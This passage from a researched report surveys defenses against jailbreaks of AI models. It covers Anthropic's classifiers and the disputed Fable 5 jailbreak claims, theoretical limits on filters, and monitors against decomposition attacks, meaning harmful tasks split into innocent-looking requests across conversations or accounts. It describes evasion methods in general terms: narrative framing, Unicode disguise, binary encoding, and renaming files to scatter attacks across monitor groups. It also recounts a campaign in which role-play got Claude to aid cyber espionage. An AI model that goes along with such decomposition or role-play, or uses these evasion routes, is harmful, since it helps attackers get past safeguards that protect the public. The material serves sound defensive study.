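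The compute savings are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1 percent as much compute as running the model. It also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, but this compares 0.05 percent with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

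In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks of constitutional classifiers. The attack apparently targeted the 2025 generation, since the paper identifies the classifiers by the results of that year's demonstration.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic extended the probe-and-classifier design to cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. When the classifiers flag a request, an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) usually answers instead.

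Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on single tasks. However, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. An automated attacker that could rewind and break a task into smaller chunks completed 5 percent of test tasks on Fable 5 and 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

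UK AISI had more success, finding a jailbreak within hours that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes extend it to several steps of an automated attack, though not reliably to whole tasks. The institute called these results interim and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models.

After the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the restrictions using several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers on topics such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that the hacker had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already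 public.

HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, attributes the claimed jailbreak to "multi-agent decomposition, Unicode tricks, and narrative framing". If that is right, the hacker divided up tasks and disguised text with unusual characters. But this doesn't establish that either technique made a classifier miss harmful content. The answers may have passed because they were harmless, as Anthropic maintains.

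The other claim came from Amazon researchers, who reported prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The claim led the US government to restrict foreign nationals' access to the model on June 12. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as contested: the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak.

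*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS says in its account whether the Amazon researchers split or encoded their prompts, so the episode is weak evidence about either technique.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a "safety margin". An attacker who disguises a request to look slightly safer may therefore get an answer that the margin would have blocked, but not a dangerous one. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. The technique did get past a safeguard, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it gave the attacker nothing that other models would not provide. Anthropic's draft severity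 scale, published after the episode, likewise gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, however it works.

The safety margin inconveniences legitimate users, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of requests in the January study, because a session can contain many requests and the new safeguards cover more subjects. Still, a rate close to 5 percent would suggest a much heavier burden on legitimate users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an outside commentary, described the filters as apparently "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating.

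In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Later models

Anthropic has since reduced some of these false positives. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, the company rewrote the biology constitution to describe in more detail which harmless uses are allowed, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent in testing. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after figures for resistance to jailbreaks.

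Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false positives on cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, and similar resistance to an automated attacker. It also reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, though on Anthropic's scale a universal jailbreak that is hard to find or use could fall short of critical. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable 5.2, released in November, as strong.

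Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had divided a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a type of vulnerability. Four of the 10 led to a working exploit, and in each case a less capable model supplied the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal, but in these sessions the testers never told Fable 5.1 what the goal was. An exchange classifier, which can compare an answer with its prompt, cannot connect requests that a user makes in separate conversations.

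## Can any defense stop a harmful task split across innocent questions?

A filter that checks each exchange separately cannot reliably stop a decomposition attack, because honest users ask the same questions. A stateful monitor can do better if it can link related requests. When attackers spread their requests over accounts that a service cannot connect, the defenses tested so far have either let the attacks through or blocked many honest users as well.

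### What a filter cannot decide

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues make two theoretical arguments against filters that judge a text's meaning. The first rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program has a given behavior, unless all programs have it or none do.

No filter can judge every prompt and answer correctly, because prompts and answers can contain programs. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would print a cake recipe. Someone could take any program that prints nothing and add an instruction to print the recipe once the program finishes. Running the filter on the new program would then show whether the original ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program.

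Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and prompt length. They argue that predicting a program's behavior is hard in practice too, citing malware detection as an example. But the theorem only rules out a filter that is right about every program. A service could block programs that its filter cannot analyze, though this would inconvenience some programmers.

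The second argument does apply to texts of limited length, and it concerns filters that see only the answer. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, that the user may hold a key the filter lacks, and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Suppose the filter allows a certain weather report and forbids a cake recipe. One possible code swaps those two texts and leaves all others unchanged. A user with that code who receives the weather report can decode it into the recipe, so the filter must block the weather report too. The same reasoning applies to every other text the filter allows, so a filter that forbids any text must block every text.

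This standard is very strict, since the filter has to block any text that could be a coded recipe, however unlikely. The swap is also unrealistic, because anyone who could describe it would already have the recipe. A real attacker would need a general-purpose cipher. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, though a model that can run code would make fewer. More importantly, the user has to tell the model which cipher to use, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their proof does not cover filters that also read the prompt. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter.

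Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Undoing the disguise takes more computation than such a filter can perform. They prove a similar limit for filters that examine the prompt and answer together, but both proofs rely on a specially constructed model, and the second also relies on a standard of harm constructed for the proof.

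### Learning from permitted answers

Mosaic prompts avoid most of these objections because they need no code. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. The user gets the pieces through the filter, perhaps in separate conversations, without revealing S. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots forbidden to harm people help poison someone because each performs one step that seems innocent.

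In their most extreme example, a service allows the model only two answers, which the user treats as 0 and 1. The user asks the model to convert a forbidden text to binary and report one digit per conversation. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character recipe would take 8,000 questions. An input filter could catch these questions because each one refers to the forbidden text, but ordinary mosaic prompts contain nothing for it to detect.

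The danger of a split task depends on how much the user learns from the answers, because the user has to know what to ask for and how the pieces fit together. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet can supply every letter of a cake recipe, but a user who could put those letters in the right order would already have the recipe.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues propose a way to measure this with multiple-choice questions. They compare the probability that an attacking model assigns to the correct option before and after it questions the target model:

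leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but in the second case the attacker still almost certainly has the wrong answer. Going from a blind guess among four options to certainty would count as 1.39.

The target was Llama-3.1-70B, with Llama Guard 3 filtering both prompts and answers. The test used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard flags when they are asked directly. With the small model Mistral-7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak. It also triggered fewer filter flags per attack (0.34 compared with 1.15). The chemistry gap (0.48 compared with 0.32) was not statistically significant with Mistral-7B, but it was with a second attacking model,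 Llama-3.1-8B.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that this test's questions came from a public collection and that leading models will usually answer them directly, so an attacker would often have no need to split them. They wrote 50 harder biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3 percent of the time when asked directly and at most 18.7 percent under four jailbreak methods. Decomposition, with a weak model combining GPT-5's answers, reached 50.6 percent. On models that were easier to jailbreak, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decomposition had no clear advantage. Better resistance to jailbreaks may therefore push attackers toward decomposition.

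Glukhov and colleagues also prove that limiting leakage limits usefulness. Their example is a defense that returns the model's real answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

and an empty answer otherwise. Here ε is the most leakage the service will accept, on average, and L is the most that a question could leak without the defense. If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, only 5 percent of answers get through. Since an attacker can ask many questions, the service also has to divide its limit among them. To hold the total to 0.1 over ten questions, it could let through only 0.5 percent of answers, even in the simplest case, where the answers do not depend on one another.

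Honest users lose the same share of answers, because the defense treats everyone alike. A service could apply it only to sensitive subjects, but it would still have to estimate L for the worst attacker and the worst question. A more general theorem in the same paper covers every defense that bounds leakage. Roughly, such a defense can remain very useful only to people whose questions are largely unrelated to the attacker's. A limit on information about biological weapons would therefore hurt biologists much more than historians.

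### Monitors that remember earlier requests

A stateful monitor is meant to avoid this drawback by looking for suspicious patterns across requests. Researchers often score such monitors by AUC, the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

The individual questions in a decomposition attack are hard to recognize as harmful. In a 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on them, and only 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. The researchers then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

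A monitor that keeps the most suspicious prompts works better than one that keeps the most recent, because an attacker can push harmful questions out of a short window by asking many harmless ones. But even with the better design, adding harmless questions considerably increased false positives. The monitor also works only if the service can trace all the questions to one user.

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, which rereads a conversation after each message and checks whether the tasks so far add up to something harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested a version of it on simulated conversations with AI agents. It reached an AUC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks and flagged 96 percent of them at a false positive rate of no more than 10 percent. A 10 percent false positive rate would be far too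 high for a real service. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message reached an AUC of 0.90, so a single message was evidently enough to make many of the attacks look suspicious.

Pramod and colleagues also found that the monitor raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 17 percent of attacks. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on the user's message just before the first harmful step. An early flag is a small fault in a real attack, but a monitor that reacts to preparatory work may also interrupt honest users. On prompt injection, the same monitor scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

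Both of these designs fail if the attacker uses a different account for each piece. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by comparing requests across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from any user. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together and determines whether to block the latest request. The system adds almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

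The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises among ordinary conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and blocked 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 percent and blocked 2.7 percent. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66 percent of attacks and the ordinary one 55 percent, both with a false positive rate of about 1.5 percent.

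Attacks on a real service are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. They also counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, but a single block might not stop a persistent attacker. Six testers with full access to the monitor found that renaming files and changing vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups. The researchers changed the design in response but acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide.

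Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack of this general kind. In September 2025 the company detected an operation against about 30 organizations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software divided the operation into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and testing passwords, that each looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also had to claim that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing defenses, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part.

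Sustained activity across many requests eventually exposed the operation, but only after a handful of intrusions had succeeded. At the peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It does not explain how it connected the accounts, and a slower attacker might have been harder to notice.

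### When the service cannot link accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask how well any monitor could do against an attacker whose accounts have no detectable connection. They imagine an ideal defender who has a record of every request, knows every link between accounts that the service can detect, and knows exactly what each answer would help someone do. The only thing the defender doesn't know is who combines the answers outside the service.

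Suppose one account asks about baking powder, another about flour and a third about oven temperatures. The accounts might belong to three strangers or to one person assembling a cake recipe that the service forbids. The service receives identical requests in both cases, so any defense has to treat them alike, however closely it analyzes the requests or the model's draft answers.

To stop the cake, the defender needs to withhold only one piece, such as the oven temperature. But if ten honest users ask the same thing and nothing distinguishes them from the attacker, stopping the attacker for certain means refusing all eleven. Refusing them half the time would halve both the attacker's chances and the cost to honest users. If attackers get one try at each piece, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

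max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the average number of honest requests the defender blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack.

The defender does much better if honest requests come from recognizable sources. If all ten honest questions about oven temperatures come from a bakery's long-standing account, the defender can trust that account and block new accounts. In Sun and colleagues' data, an ideal defender could then stop every one-try attack while blocking about 0.80 percent of harmless requests for the same pieces. When the honest requests also came from new accounts, the defender had to block 17.54 percent of them.

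Retries remove most of this advantage. With blocking capped at 1 percent, the attack success rate in the favorable arrangement rose from zero to 37 percent with two tries per piece and to 92 percent with sixteen. Attackers can also learn from each refusal which approaches get through, while the defender never finds out whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, attackers who adapted this way typically succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for those who stuck to one approach.

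To test practical defenses, Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that commercial models refused outright, though a model would supply the pieces one at a time. They matched these with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and compared ten policies, including no defense. An acceptable policy could block at most 1 percent of the matched harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The table shows results for seven of the ten policies, with one try per piece, on task families that the researchers had not used to develop the defenses.

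| Defense | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier that reads one request | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Grouping across accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to a list of known pieces | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Model that reads earlier requests and task descriptions | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Model that reads a running summary | 2.5% | 64.7% |
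| Perfect knowledge of the pieces, pooled across all users | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy within the limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on the first try and all of them on the second. With perfect knowledge of the pieces, a defense that pooled everyone's requests stopped every attack but blocked a quarter of the matched harmless requests. A defense that kept a separate record for each account blocked no honest users but stopped no attacker who used new accounts.

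Some of these failures may be partly due to how the researchers adapted the defenses. For example, four defenses used a judge that read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests were also artificial, and public data do not show how often real users ask for the same pieces as attackers. This frequency matters because defenses did better when such requests were scarce. With only one matched harmless request for each attack request, one acceptable policy held attack success to 40 percent on the first try, but success rose to 84 percent by the fifth.

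The 1 percent limit is also a choice, and a strict one, because it applies to matched requests rather than all traffic. If matched requests made up 0.1 percent of traffic, blocking a quarter of them would affect about 0.025 percent of traffic, half the share that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers blocked. A service might accept this rate of blocking for the most dangerous subjects, although the people it turned away would often be specialists with good reason to ask, and no real defense would recognize the pieces perfectly.

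In theory, a service can withstand unlimited retries if it refuses at least one essential piece to everyone. Otherwise, Sun and colleagues conclude, it needs evidence or controls beyond the requests. Identity checks could link accounts to a person, and charging for each new account would make repeated fresh starts expensive. Brown and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest that AI companies could borrow the "know your customer" checks that banks use. A service could also control how people use its answers, such as by running generated code only in a restricted environment or reserving sensitive help for authorized users. However, identity checks reduce privacy and shut out some legitimate users, and a restricted environment doesn't help if users can copy the answer and use it elsewhere.
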